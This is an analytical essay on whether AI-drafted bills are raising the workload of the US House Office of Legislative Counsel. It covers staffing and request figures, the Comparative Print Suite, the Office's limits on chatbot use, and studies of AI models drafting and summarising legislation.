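ChatGPT came out about five weeks before the 117th Congress ended. By then, nearly four-fifths of the growth in bills between the 114th and 118th Congresses had already happened. The 118th added 855 bills, an increase of 9 percent, compared with an average of about 14 percent for the three Congresses before it. Some of those additional bills may have started in a chatbot, but the trend gives no reason to think many did.

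Introduced bills are only part of the Office's work. In the 118th Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments, or about 52,000 pieces of drafting in two years. The number of amendments was 46 percent higher than in the 114th Congress, when the Office prepared 14,682.

A high bill count can reflect duplicates rather than more ideas. Burke noted that the 118th Congress was the first since 1977 in which members introduced more than 10,000 House bills, and that limits on cosponsorship had led to many duplicates in 1977. A member who wanted to back a colleague's popular proposal might have to introduce a copy of it. Copies make very little work for a drafting office, so the 1977 total is a weaker measure of workload than the recent totals.

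Growth has continued in the current Congress. House bill numbers had reached H.R. 7927 in the Congressional Record of 12 March 2026, already more than the 115th Congress introduced in two years. By 22 May they had reached H.R. 9010, the bill that funds Congress. Members introduced about 15 bills a day between those dates. Less than half that pace for the rest of the year would exceed the 118th Congress's total.

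### More lawyers, fewer veterans

The Office has grown too. It had 73 attorneys in April 2025, and Burke testified in March 2026 that it had 78, along with 23 support staff, according to The Next Web. The number of attorneys has roughly kept up with the number of bills, with 157 introduced bills per attorney in the 115th Congress and 155 in the 118th.

The Next Web also reports that the number of attorneys has risen 59 percent since the 116th Congress, but the table above shows a rise of 47 percent, from 53 to 78. Burke's newer testimony probably compared first sessions with first sessions. A 59 percent rise to 78 implies a starting point of 49, which would fit between the 47 attorneys of 2018 and the 53 of 2020.

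The Office's attorneys are less experienced as a group than they were in 2018. The share with less than ten years' service rose from 40 percent that year to 56 percent in April 2025 and 58 percent in the 2026 testimony. The share with 30 years or more fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 9 percent in April 2025. Since 2018, the number of attorneys with at least ten years' service has grown from about 28 to about 33, while the number with less than ten has grown from about 19 to about 45.

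This matters because the veterans, who know their areas of law best, have to train the newcomers, and they have the least time to teach when their team is overloaded. Burke called this problem a "training bottleneck." The Office had about three veterans for every two newer attorneys in 2018, and now has about three for every four. A new hire can slow a busy team down for a while, because experts have less time to draft when they are explaining subjects such as Medicare's structure.

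The Office tried to get around this in its 2025 budget year. It hired 11 attorneys instead of the usual four to six, and four of the 11 had worked there before. Those four could start drafting at once and help train the others. Their return may be why average experience rose from 11.4 to 12.1 years even as the Office expanded.

TaxProf Blog contrasts the growing volume of AI text with human expertise that "remains relatively fixed". A crude measure of the Office's expertise is the number of attorneys multiplied by their average years of experience. That total was about 729 years in the 115th Congress and 726 in the 117th, while the number of introduced bills rose 31 percent. The blog's description is accurate for that period, though chatbots did not cause the increase in bills. By April 2025 the total had risen to about 883 years. The measure doesn't account for differences in skill between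 attorneys with the same experience, or for specialization, since a tax drafter's 30 years are of little use to a colleague drafting a farm bill.

### What an average attorney's load leaves out

The Office received 23,239 requests over 13 months, or about 300 for each of its 78 attorneys, which is roughly one every working day. In the 118th Congress the figure was at least 320, based on the 68 attorneys of its second session. The Office probably had fewer attorneys in 2023, when most of those requests arrived, which would make the real figure higher. The average load has therefore fallen, because the number of attorneys grew faster than the number of requests.

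Requests arrive unevenly, though. The Office received about 77 requests per attorney in the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, a monthly rate close to twice that of the rest of the period. It may have been badly behind in March 2025 even if it looks well staffed over the full 13 months.

Workloads also vary by subject. Burke gave the example of the health finance team, which has to concentrate on a health bill when a committee is about to amend and vote on it, while requests for new bills pile up. Attorneys who specialise in other subjects may be less busy that week but can't easily take over. If outside groups use chatbots mostly for health or tax proposals, two or three teams could be badly overloaded without much change in the Office's average workload.

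The requests vary widely in size. An amendment that moves money between two accounts may take a few lines. The defence bill for 2025 left committee at 1,008 pages and left the House at 1,484, after the House agreed to 338 amendments. A count of requests gives small and large jobs the same weight, and presumably does the same for formatting jobs and full legal reviews.

### Whether AI can add work without adding requests

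The Office could be receiving a large amount of AI-drafted text even though its total number of requests barely rose, because most of that text may arrive in requests it would have received anyway. For example, a staffer who would once have sent a paragraph asking for rural ambulance grants might now send twelve pages from Claude. The Office would still record one request, but the attorney might need several more hours for it, or less time than before if the staffer has done careful work.

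If each of the 78 attorneys worked 2,000 hours over the 13 months and spent all of it on requests, they had an average of 6.7 hours per request. The table gives a rough estimate of how total working hours would change if some requests came with AI-drafted text. It uses the invented figures for time added and saved from the earlier comparison of a good AI draft with a bad one.

| Share of requests with AI-drafted text | Each draft costs 4 extra hours | Half cost 4 extra hours, half save 2 | Each draft saves 2 hours |
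|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | +6% | +1.5% | −3% |
| 30 percent | +18% | +4.5% | −9% |

The number of requests is the same in every cell. The Office would need 14 more attorneys in the worst case and seven fewer in the best. No published figure rules out any of these outcomes, because nobody has reported how long requests take, how many contain AI-drafted text, or how many errors that text has compared with drafts from before 2022.

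Hours per request could also be rising for reasons unrelated to AI. Michele Stockwell's *FY2027 Appropriations Priorities* (2026), a letter to House appropriators from the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, points to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A bill that gives an agency power now has to do so more explicitly, which takes longer to draft. The letter also notes that committees have lost staff and funding. With fewer committee experts to settle the policy, the Office's attorneys have more questions to ask, whoever wrote the draft.

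In the same letter, Stockwell writes that drafting requests "have skyrocketed". He sent it on 20 March 2026, three days after the budget hearing for which the House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) lists Burke as a witness. The description is fair for the past decade, or for the first 60 days of 2025, but it doesn't fit the 13-month figure in Burke's testimony that week.

Burke was more careful about AI, writing only that the Office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term. His wording suggests that AI had not yet added much by March 2026. He had the Office's records and a budget to defend, but he still presented the increase as a forecast. Legal technologist Ari Hershowitz made a much bolder forecast to Politico, saying that the problem was "already at 10" and that "now you multiply it by 100". Even if all 1,260 extra requests in the 13-month comparison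 came from AI, they would be about 5 percent of the total.

But the counts stop around the beginning of February 2026, and Politico's article appeared in mid-August. House offices had only been able to sign up for Copilot since January, and newer versions of the chatbots came out between February and August. Burke's forecast may have come true by the summer, which would reconcile his testimony with what Dahlkamp's sources described. Or the sources may have been struck by a small number of terrible drafts. At least until February, AI did not bring a large net increase in requests, and the Office had enough other problems to explain why its lawyers felt overworked.

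The Office could use an AI detector to compare drafts from before and after ChatGPT's release, but it could learn more by counting errors in them. Its new document system keeps each client's emails and drafts together. The Office could match drafts by subject and length, then compare wrong citations per page and rounds of questions to the client. This would show whether incoming text has become worse, even if nobody admits to using a chatbot.

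## The Office's own software and its limits on AI

The Office already has a program, the Comparative Print Suite, that can catch some wrong citations within seconds. It finds the amendatory instructions in a bill, applies them to a copy of current law, and displays the law with the deletions and additions marked. The Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) lists the suite among the House's uses of AI. But the program works very differently from ChatGPT, and it can't write a bill.

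Since 1929, House committees have had to publish a comparison with current law for each bill they report. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) says that for a large bill this could mean weeks of applying thousands of amendments by hand. In 2017 the House extended the requirement to bills on their way to the floor, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020). The Clerk and the Office met the first deadline with adapted older tools, and the House contracted for the present software in August 2018. Ari Hershowitz, who warned Politico about "thousands of bugs", helped build that software.

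### How the Suite carries out a bill

Suppose a bill strikes "hearing aids or examinations therefor," from section 1862(a)(7) of the Social Security Act. The Suite would handle the instruction in five steps:

1. It searches the bill for phrases such as "is amended", which signal an amendatory instruction.
2. It splits the instruction at that phrase. The words before it identify the law, and the words after it give the change. The software translates both parts into a formal language that a computer can execute. The second part becomes roughly `strike search("hearing aids or examinations therefor,")`.
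3. It fetches the paragraph from a database of current law, in the version that matches the bill's date.
4. It looks for exactly those words in the paragraph and deletes them. If they occur more than once and the bill doesn't say to strike them in each place, the software issues a warning or an error.
5. It saves the amended paragraph separately from the original and displays the change.

A committee lawyer quoted in an October 2020 report by the Office of the Clerk had spent about 45 minutes preparing by hand a comparison that the software produced in 10 seconds.

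The translation step works because drafters use a small vocabulary in these instructions. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz analysed 284,094 amendatory phrases from 2005 to 2018 and found that 130 words, such as "striking" and "redesignating", covered 97.3 percent of them. The builders then defined what each word does in an instruction. They left out bills that had not advanced past introduction, because later versions follow standard drafting more closely. A chatbot usually imitates the standard phrases well, but the software would probably fail to process a draft with wording such as "take hearing aids off the list".

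The House released the Suite to all its staff in October 2022, though the Office's lawyers had used earlier versions for years. According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2022), everyone in the House can use the Basic Edition, which displays bills and compares two versions. Staff must take an online course to get the Advanced Edition, which shows how a bill changes current law and accepts uploaded drafts. The Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) reports that all Legislative Counsel staff have advanced access, as do more than 400 House staff and more than 70 in Senate offices. The House figure was 370 at the end of 2022. Most staffers who get a bill from a chatbot therefore can't use the Suite to check it against current law unless they take the course.

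### What the published test measured

Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the software on bills from the 117th Congress (2021–2022).

| Result | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change completed | 134,254 | 69.1% |
| Law or provision not found | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| Law found, but its text did not fit the instruction | 21,905 | 11.3% |
| Instruction or citation not understood | 10,670 | 5.5% |
| Not explained | 3,346 | 1.7% |
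| Total | 194,151 | 100% |

The paper emphasises that the software could translate 94.5 percent of the instructions, but the software completed only 69 percent. Neither figure measures how often a completed change was correct. That would require checking a sample of the results against comparisons that lawyers had prepared by hand, and the paper reports no such check. According to Roll Call's *Confused by Congress' bills?*, the deputy clerk told a House committee in 2019 that an early version was about 90 percent there and that the Office's staff had to check its output.

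An error message is also weak evidence that the drafter made a mistake. Most of the "not found" errors occurred because the database lacked the law, and the paper doesn't report how many of the text mismatches were drafting errors. At these rates, a bill with 40 amendatory instructions would produce about 12 failures on average, and a lawyer would have to check each one. The rate may be lower now, since the Clerk's staff have kept improving the software and its data, but the Clerk's 2026 report gives no new figure.

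### "There's no hallucinations"

According to The Next Web, the Suite returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. "There's no hallucinations," Hershowitz told Politico.

If a draft strikes "hearing aids *and* examinations therefor" but the law has "or" instead of "and", the Suite searches for the exact phrase, doesn't find it, and reports that it could not carry out the amendment. A chatbot asked to show the amended paragraph might well delete the phrase anyway, because the drafter's intention is obvious. This would hide a mistake in the text that Congress would vote on.

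Nothing built into a chatbot forces it to stop when the words aren't there. Some next word is always the most probable, so it produces an answer, which may or may not be a warning that the words are missing. A chatbot that can run code could perform the same exact search as the Suite, but the user would have to make sure that it did. Mador-Haim, Hershowitz and colleagues (2021) drew a similar contrast in *Comparative Print Project*, their slides for a conference of parliaments. They wrote that people tolerate imprecision in typical language software, but that a successfully processed amendment should be precise.

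Hershowitz is right that the Suite can't hallucinate in the usual sense, because it retrieves the law from a database instead of generating it. But it can still be wrong, because the database may hold an old version of a section or the software may misread a complicated instruction. It will also carry out a clear instruction that does the wrong thing. The table shows how it would probably treat several errors, judging by how it works.

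| Problem in the draft | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The cited section does not exist | Error message |
| The words to strike are not in the law | Error message |
| A new paragraph goes into the wrong section | The Suite makes the change and displays it there |
| "State" covers only the 50 states, but the member wanted DC too | The Suite displays the definition without a warning |
| The tax credit is nonrefundable, but the member wanted a refundable one | The Suite displays the credit without a warning |
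| A standalone grant programme duplicates an existing one | The comparison shows no change to current law |

The display can reveal errors that trigger no message. For example, anyone who read the comparison would notice if a bill put a rule about hearing aids into the section on the National Science Foundation's functions.

Standalone programmes are a bigger gap, because a bill that creates one, such as the rural ambulance bill, might contain no amendatory instructions to compare with current law. The Clerk's October 2020 report warned that standalone provisions matter as much as those that amend existing law. The Suite includes a separate Bill Viewer for reading them, which can list the terms a bill defines, but a person still has to judge whether the definitions are right.

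### What AI the Office may use

Everyone on the Office's staff has access to the Suite, which uses AI. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna wrote in June 2026 that the Office may not use AI, which is wrong if she meant all AI. It is harder to say whether the Office's lawyers may use chatbots.

Some of the Office's staff had probably tried a chatbot by mid-2024. The Committee on House Administration reported that the Chief Administrative Officer was then gathering feedback from House support offices, including Legislative Counsel, on paid ChatGPT accounts. The report doesn't say what the Office's staff used the accounts for. Burke's April 2025 testimony did not mention chatbots.

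House support offices were due to get access to Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, according to a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The Next Web reported that Burke, in his March 2026 testimony, said the Office had organised a group of staff to evaluate Copilot, as authorised by the House. The stated aim was to make work such as legal research more efficient. The same month, Wilson (2026) proposed giving the Office $50,000 to compare at least two technology platforms, partly so that it wouldn't commit to one supplier too early.

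In August 2026, Politico quoted Charlotte Lee saying that the Office's lawyers can't use "[commercially available]" AI. The square brackets mean that an editor supplied those words, so Lee may have put the restriction more broadly or more vaguely.

Copilot is a commercial product, so Lee's statement and Burke's testimony conflict if both are meant literally and describe the same period. Most likely, a small group is allowed to test Copilot while the other lawyers are not allowed to use commercial chatbots on clients' drafts. Lee may instead have been thinking of public chatbots rather than the House's version of Copilot, which comes with "heightened legal and data protections", according to the September 2025 announcement that Axios reported. The evaluation may also have ended before August. None of these statements suggests that the Office's lawyers are allowed to draft bills with a chatbot.

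### Reasons for caution

Burke's reported testimony doesn't include a reason for the limits, but the Office's duties provide several. The Office treats even the existence of a request as confidential, and a lawyer who pasted a draft into a public chatbot would be sending it to an outside company. That company might have a direct interest in the bill. For instance, a bill like Ted Lieu and Jerry Moran's, which would create an emergency kill switch for AI systems, could regulate the company whose chatbot the lawyer used.

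A contract with the supplier can reduce that risk. Copilot also poses a risk inside the Office, because it can connect to a user's email and stored files, and the same lawyer may be drafting for a bill's sponsor and its opponents. If Copilot searched all the lawyer's files, it could put one client's unpublished wording into another client's draft. The Office would need to separate clients' files before connecting Copilot to them.

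Mistakes by the Office are also harder to catch than mistakes by a staffer, because a staffer's wrong citation normally goes to one of the Office's lawyers, while a lawyer's mistake may never reach another specialist. In 2014 testimony reproduced by Budget Counsel, the Office said it aimed to produce legally sufficient drafts, avoid drafting errors and prevent future litigation. The House's AI guardrails call for thorough testing before anyone deploys a tool, and the Copilot evaluation appears to follow that approach.

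Rep. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, has named bias as another risk of AI in the House. When a chatbot fills a gap in a request, it makes a policy choice that the Office's lawyers aren't allowed to make. If those choices tended to favour one party and the lawyers didn't notice, the Office would no longer be neutral. A member who distrusted the company behind the chatbot might also stop trusting the Office's drafts, even if the chatbot had no bias.

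### Lee's objection

Lee called the arrangement "a complete incongruency", because members and interest groups may write with AI while the lawyers who check their work may not. The House had accepted AI-assisted drafting outside the Office by December 2023, when its list of AI uses included help with bills, mainly for correcting grammar, refining drafts and summarising. Lee works for a company that sells software to governments, so she has both expertise and a commercial interest in the question.

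Her objection is strong as a complaint about workload, because chatbots speed up the people who send drafts while the lawyers who receive them still have to check them largely by hand. But the difference in rules makes sense for public chatbots, because confidentiality protects the client. A member may put her own draft into Claude, but her lawyer would need her permission to do so. It is harder to defend a ban on AI tools that run entirely under the House's control, or on using AI to search published statutes without revealing a client's draft.

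### What a checking tool would save

The Suite could help most when a bad draft first arrives. If half of the draft's amendatory instructions fail even though the database contains the laws they cite, the lawyer has good reason to stop reading and ask the client about the policy before spending hours on text she may have to replace.

If she does repair the draft, a checking tool can save her at most the time she would spend reading and checking. In the earlier invented example of a twelve-page bill, that took 5 of the 16 hours. Even if software did all of it instantly, she would still need 11 hours for questions, corrections and explanations, only one hour less than drafting from scratch. The Suite can't do all the checking, because it doesn't check whether a real provision is the right one to amend.

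The Suite can also help when a client sends back a revised draft. A chatbot asked to fix one paragraph may rearrange the whole bill, and ordinary comparison software handles moved text poorly. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021) gives the example of a wilderness bill that the House Rules Committee had combined with five others. Microsoft Word marked all the old text as deleted and all the combined text as new. The Suite recognised much of the unchanged text, but it didn't make clear which three paragraphs the committee had removed from one long list.

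A language model such as Copilot could check for problems that the Suite does not. It might, for example, flag a draft that leaves DC out of its definition of "State" when the Act it amends includes DC. The lawyer would still have to ask the member whether the programme should cover DC.

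## How well AI models draft legislation

Wade Ballou and Daniel Schuman both think AI should not write laws, though neither objects to AI in Congress generally. According to The Next Web, Ballou thinks it can help lawmakers process information but cannot replace the art of drafting. In June 2026, Schuman's organisation, the American Governance Institute (2026), urged the House to press the Congressional Research Service to modernise as AI changes how Congress gathers and analyses information.

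Schuman's standard, a draft "that you would want to enact into law", is high. Many drafts by human staffers would also fail it, which is one reason the Office exists. A chatbot's draft could fail it and still be a useful first draft.

Sanders and Schneier (2025), by contrast, argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI is already writing law, since it takes only one legislator or assistant using it to draft a bill. Their example is Porto Alegre, Brazil, which in 2023 enacted a short AI-written ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillors who voted for it did not know that ChatGPT had written it, so its passage is better evidence that legislators may ask little about a text than that the text was good.

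### What state legislators use it for

State legislators, who often have little help, praise AI most warmly. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota with no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation.

Her colleague in the state's lower house, Kent Roe, runs first drafts of bills through Grok, xAI's chatbot. He asks it to refine his ideas, look for similar laws in other states, and apply what he calls a "constitutional stress test". "Honestly I love it," he said in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). The same article cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44 percent of state legislative staff had used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024. Those figures cover every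 kind of work, so they don't show how many staff use AI for drafting.

Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House, uses language models more carefully. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that she uses them to summarise bills, compare state laws and suggest changes to particular provisions. Research with these tools led her to a California privacy law, and after contacting the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, she introduced a bill based on it. Much of her wording could therefore start from a statute that human lawyers had drafted, which is much safer than asking a chatbot to write a bill from scratch. She also asks another person to review her proposals. She worries that chatbots let people "think they have a lawyer in their pocket", and that a lobbyist's AI-drafted text could reach a committee without any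 lawyer reading it, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

These legislators can judge well whether AI saves them time, but they are less well placed to judge the legal text. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's legislative research council, told The Economist that lawyers, editors and researchers still oversee bills drafted with AI. If those staff fix a definition in one of Roe's drafts, he may remember only that Grok gave him a good start. The satisfied legislators and the Office's lawyers who complain could both be accurately describing the same kind of draft.

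### Summarising and explaining bills

The best-known test of AI on American bills is the Congressional Research Service's trial of bill summaries, whose pass rate of under 3 percent is easy to misread. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the service tried six models over two years on about 1,000 bills and judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Legis1, a platform for congressional news and data, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which would mean that fewer than 90 were acceptable. It would also mean that not every model summarised every bill, since that would have produced about 6,000 summaries.

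The models were probably old by the time Karen Donfried, the service's director, described the trial at a House hearing in June 2026. *Pulling Threads*, an issue of the First Branch Forecast newsletter published by Schuman's institute, dates the test to 2024 and says the result is hard to evaluate without more detail on the method. After the hearing, Nick Wagner of Learning Journey AI ran his own benchmark and found extremely high accuracy for all the models mentioned, at very low cost.

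Newer models and stricter grading may each explain part of the gap. If the Congressional Research Service required a summary to meet all four criteria, a model that met each one independently 42 percent of the time would pass only 3 percent of the time. Research benchmarks tend to be more forgiving. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting leading models for national use, describes a test on 3,269 US bills in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each summary with a reference summary and grades it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. One misleading word might lower a summary's score slightly on this test, whereas an analyst at the service might reject the summary.

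The 3 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots that House staff were using in August 2026. The service planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, which may provide better evidence. Meanwhile, Donfried is looking for smaller jobs for AI. She told the Committee on House Administration that her staff had broken summarising into steps, and that a tool could start by identifying which bills are heading for a floor vote.

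Explaining why a law should change seems to be easier for models than drafting the change. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on 15 changes to Romanian law, asking for the official statement of reasons that accompanies such a change, five times per model. An AI judge scored how close each answer came to the real statement. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, averaged 4.64 out of 5, about the same as GPT-5-chat. Its score for factual alignment was lower, at 4.09. The models were given the changes to justify, so they did not have to decide what the law should be or how to word it.

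### The FoRGED Act experiment

George Mason University ran a larger experiment in which AI models analysed a single American bill but did not write one. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick describe it in *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting*, a white paper from the Baroni Center for Government Contracting dated 10 June 2025. The models tested were therefore more than a year old when Politico's article appeared.

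Sen. Roger Wicker's FoRGED Act, a bill to overhaul how the Defense Department buys things, listed 283 existing provisions to repeal. Beutel and Nicewick wrote 10 questions about each repeal and four about each of 30 recommendations, for a total of 2,950 prompts. They put the questions to ChatGPT and Grok 3 and found that Grok gave high-quality answers, in some cases ten times as fast as its competitors. They call this process "training", but they describe a spreadsheet that combined the name of each provision with a standard question. One prompt asked for the positive effects of a section in under 500 words.

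A panel then criticised the results. It included professional staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and Peter Levine, a former general counsel of that committee. The panel liked the discussion of sunset clauses, which make a provision expire after a set time, and one member said that AI could have done the background research for a recent study in minutes. But the AI had wrongly claimed that one title of the bill would increase scrutiny of mergers. Panel members complained that the answers sounded authoritative when the AI lacked the information, and that some relied on press releases, which in Washington are almost always one-sided.

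The white paper gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell how common mistakes like the one about mergers were. Its conclusion that AI "might excel at technical drafting" also goes beyond the experiment, because nobody asked the models to draft statutory text. The panel's comments support a narrower conclusion, that in 2025 a chatbot could speed up research on a complicated bill, but a staffer who relied on its account of what the bill did might have misinformed a senator.

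### Applying, amending and drafting

A drafter needs to foresee how a sentence will apply to particular cases. For example, if a grant is open to "a county that operates an ambulance service", it is unclear whether a county that pays a private company to run one qualifies. Tests of whether models can apply existing rules are therefore relevant to drafting, even though the tests don't involve writing law.

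Current models draft legislation imperfectly. Vals AI, a company that tests models, measured how well 2026 models handle the rules of SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed for five of the models, with and without web search, and in conversations of one or several turns.

| Model | Neither | Several turns | Web search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
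| Claude Fable 5 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.4 | 52.9 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.6 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 49.5 |

The choice of model mattered more than the search tool. Haiku's score more than doubled with both aids but was still well below Fable's score without either. Web search lowered Gemini's score. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best score today is probably higher than 71.7 percent.

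Having the right law does not guarantee the right answer either. In their Thai experiment with 13 open-weight models, Akarajaradwong and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed with the court when given the sections it had cited. Where those sections had not changed since the case, the models agreed about 61 percent of the time. Where Parliament had since repealed them, the models agreed 58.4 percent of the time when given the law as it stood at the time of the case and 53.9 percent when given the current text. The best proprietary models might do considerably better.

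Models can also change a rule while restating it. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt to turn Article 6 of the EU's data protection law, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data, into if-then rules a computer can execute. The model recovered much of the article's structure, but it sometimes simplified or added conditions, which changed the scope of key terms. A bill that narrows "State" to the 50 states has the same kind of defect. The model had the text of Article 6, so a missing source cannot have caused its errors.

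Nobody appears to have published a test in which experienced lawyers grade whole federal bills, or amendments to federal statutes, drafted by the latest models. Such a test would be expensive because, unlike a multiple-choice test, it would have no answer key. Two good lawyers could write the rural ambulance bill in quite different words, so a grader would have to read each version in full and know what the sponsor wanted.

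Without that test, experts give conflicting opinions. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes drafting as perhaps what language models do best in policymaking. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) calls commercial models "currently limited in the domain of drafting law". The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use "drafting" differently. The first uses it to mean producing fluent first drafts, clearer rewrites, and versions of the same content for different audiences. The second is about drafting the law itself, and it acknowledges that specially adapted models can write impressive legal documents such as those in private law. Unlike a contract, which binds the people who sign it and whose signers can usually renegotiate a bad clause, a statute has to fit the rest of the code and binds people who never saw the draft.

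Length probably matters as much as the kind of task. A careful person can check a one-sentence appropriations amendment from Copilot in minutes. Ballou's distinction between drafting and processing information may therefore be the wrong one, since some drafting is easy and some processing, such as explaining accurately what a defence bill would do, is hard.

### Tools built for legislative work

A general chatbot answers from its training and whatever it finds on the web. A legislative tool usually adds selected documents, instructions for one type of job, and links to its sources. It may run on the same language model as the chatbot, so any advantage depends on whether those additions work.

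The Republican Study Committee, the main conservative group among House Republicans, has built such a tool for budget bills. Rep. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, calls it the "Byrd Bot", after the Senate's Byrd rule. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. A reconciliation bill, which carries out budget instructions, needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars "extraneous" matter from it. Under one test in the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), a provision is extraneous if it has no budgetary effect. Money for rural ambulances could pass that test, but a requirement that every ambulance carry a particular radio would fail if it didn't affect the federal budget.

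Other parts of the rule require more judgment, such as the exclusion of provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to a wider policy. The Senate parliamentarian, an unelected official, advises on whether a provision breaks the rule. In 2021 she ruled against a federal minimum wage increase, although it would have affected spending and revenue.

The Republican Study Committee (2026) describes the Byrd Bot as "trained on thousands of Byrd Rule documents" to generate text that complies with the rule. On 13 January 2026, the group released a $1.6 trillion plan of spending and tax cuts crafted with the bot's help, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Arrington told the Deseret News (2026) that the bot would run scenarios on historical data and help Republicans anticipate the parliamentarian's objections, but added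 that "you can't model completely" the human element. Rep. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, found it strange that his opponents needed AI to follow the Senate's rules.

None of the coverage includes a test of the bot or names the model it runs on. "Trained" might mean that developers adjusted a model on the documents, or only that the bot searches them. A fair test would be to withhold the parliamentarian's 2025 rulings, ask the bot to predict them, and compare its predictions with a budget lawyer's. Even a very good score would leave most drafting questions unanswered. For example, a tax credit can satisfy the Byrd rule but be nonrefundable when its sponsor wanted it to be refundable.

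Commercial products are intended for a wider market. McQue reports that Vulcan Technologies, founded in 2025, advertises a "regulatory operating system" that gathers federal, state and local laws, regulations and court decisions. The company says users can ask it legal questions and have it draft statutes or regulations with supporting citations. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use it to find regulations they could cut, a task that mainly involves searching and comparing existing text.

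FiscalNote sells PolicyNote, which tracks bills and executive actions, forecasts whether bills will pass, and helps with drafting. The company says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government but has not identified which bodies use the product.

Basic facts about these companies are in dispute. McQue wrote that Vulcan said its tools were in use at the US Department of Education and at a deregulation campaign group in South Carolina. A commenter who identified himself as Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, replied under the article that the company works with neither. McQue gives no accuracy figures for either company's drafting. Two established legal research tools did poorly on state unemployment law, so a legal product isn't necessarily better than a good chatbot.

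Some researchers limit the language model's role. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), the model translates tax rules and the facts of a case into code, and a separate program works out the answer by following fixed logical steps. The Comparative Print Suite is reliable because of a similar limit, and neither system decides what a bill should do.

### Weak models or hurried staff

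The errors that Politico's sources described could come from the limits of AI or from people using it in a hurry. TaxProf Blog leans towards the second explanation. It describes a "workflow problem" in Congress, in which a chatbot is the only step between an idea and a supposed statute.

Results depend on the prompt. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o answered better about a contradiction in the tax code when researchers pointed it towards the problem, but struggled to find the contradiction without expert guidance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may well find it unaided. But a staffer who doesn't know that "State" has several legal definitions wouldn't know to ask a model to check for them.

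Repeating a prompt is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Roe told The Economist that he sometimes runs a prompt "ten times or a hundred times over" to find the right answer. This can expose random errors, such as a wrong section number that appears in only three answers out of ten, but not an assumption that the model makes every time. If he asked for a tax credit and all hundred drafts made it nonrefundable, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that he wanted it that way.

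Some staff seem to use weaker models, or good ones without search. Staffers told The Washington Post in 2026 that their tools occasionally invent bills that don't exist. The best models now almost never invent a section of law, at least on the Thai test, and a chatbot that looked up the bill number would be unlikely to invent a bill.

Most of the reported errors therefore probably come more from hurried use and ordinary models than from a fixed limit of AI. Sources gave two examples of bad wording, the wrong form of federal money and the narrow definition of a state, and both can arise when nobody has told the chatbot what the member wants. But the results on food aid and European privacy law suggest that haste doesn't explain every error. A staffer could write a good prompt, use a leading model with search, and still get a provision that covers the wrong people in a way that is easy to miss.

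An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take perhaps 30 past requests, with the clients' permission, and first write down exactly what each member wanted. They would then produce four drafts of each bill:

| | One-line prompt | Full answers to the Office's usual questions, plus current law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Draft A | Draft B |
| Best available model | Draft C | Draft D |

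Lawyers would count the errors without knowing which draft was which. If C were nearly as good as D, better models would fix most of the problems, even for careless users. If B were good and C bad, the problem would be what staff tell the chatbot. Serious errors in D would support Schuman's view, at least for the models tested.

The lawyers should also grade first drafts that staffers wrote without AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI "might be an improvement on some of them". Cary Coglianese, also a law professor, at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed comparing how well people and language models find errors in the same draft bills. Either result would be more useful to the Office than another general opinion about AI, because its lawyers must decide how to handle the drafts that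 staffers and lobbyists send.

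## Proposals to reduce the burden

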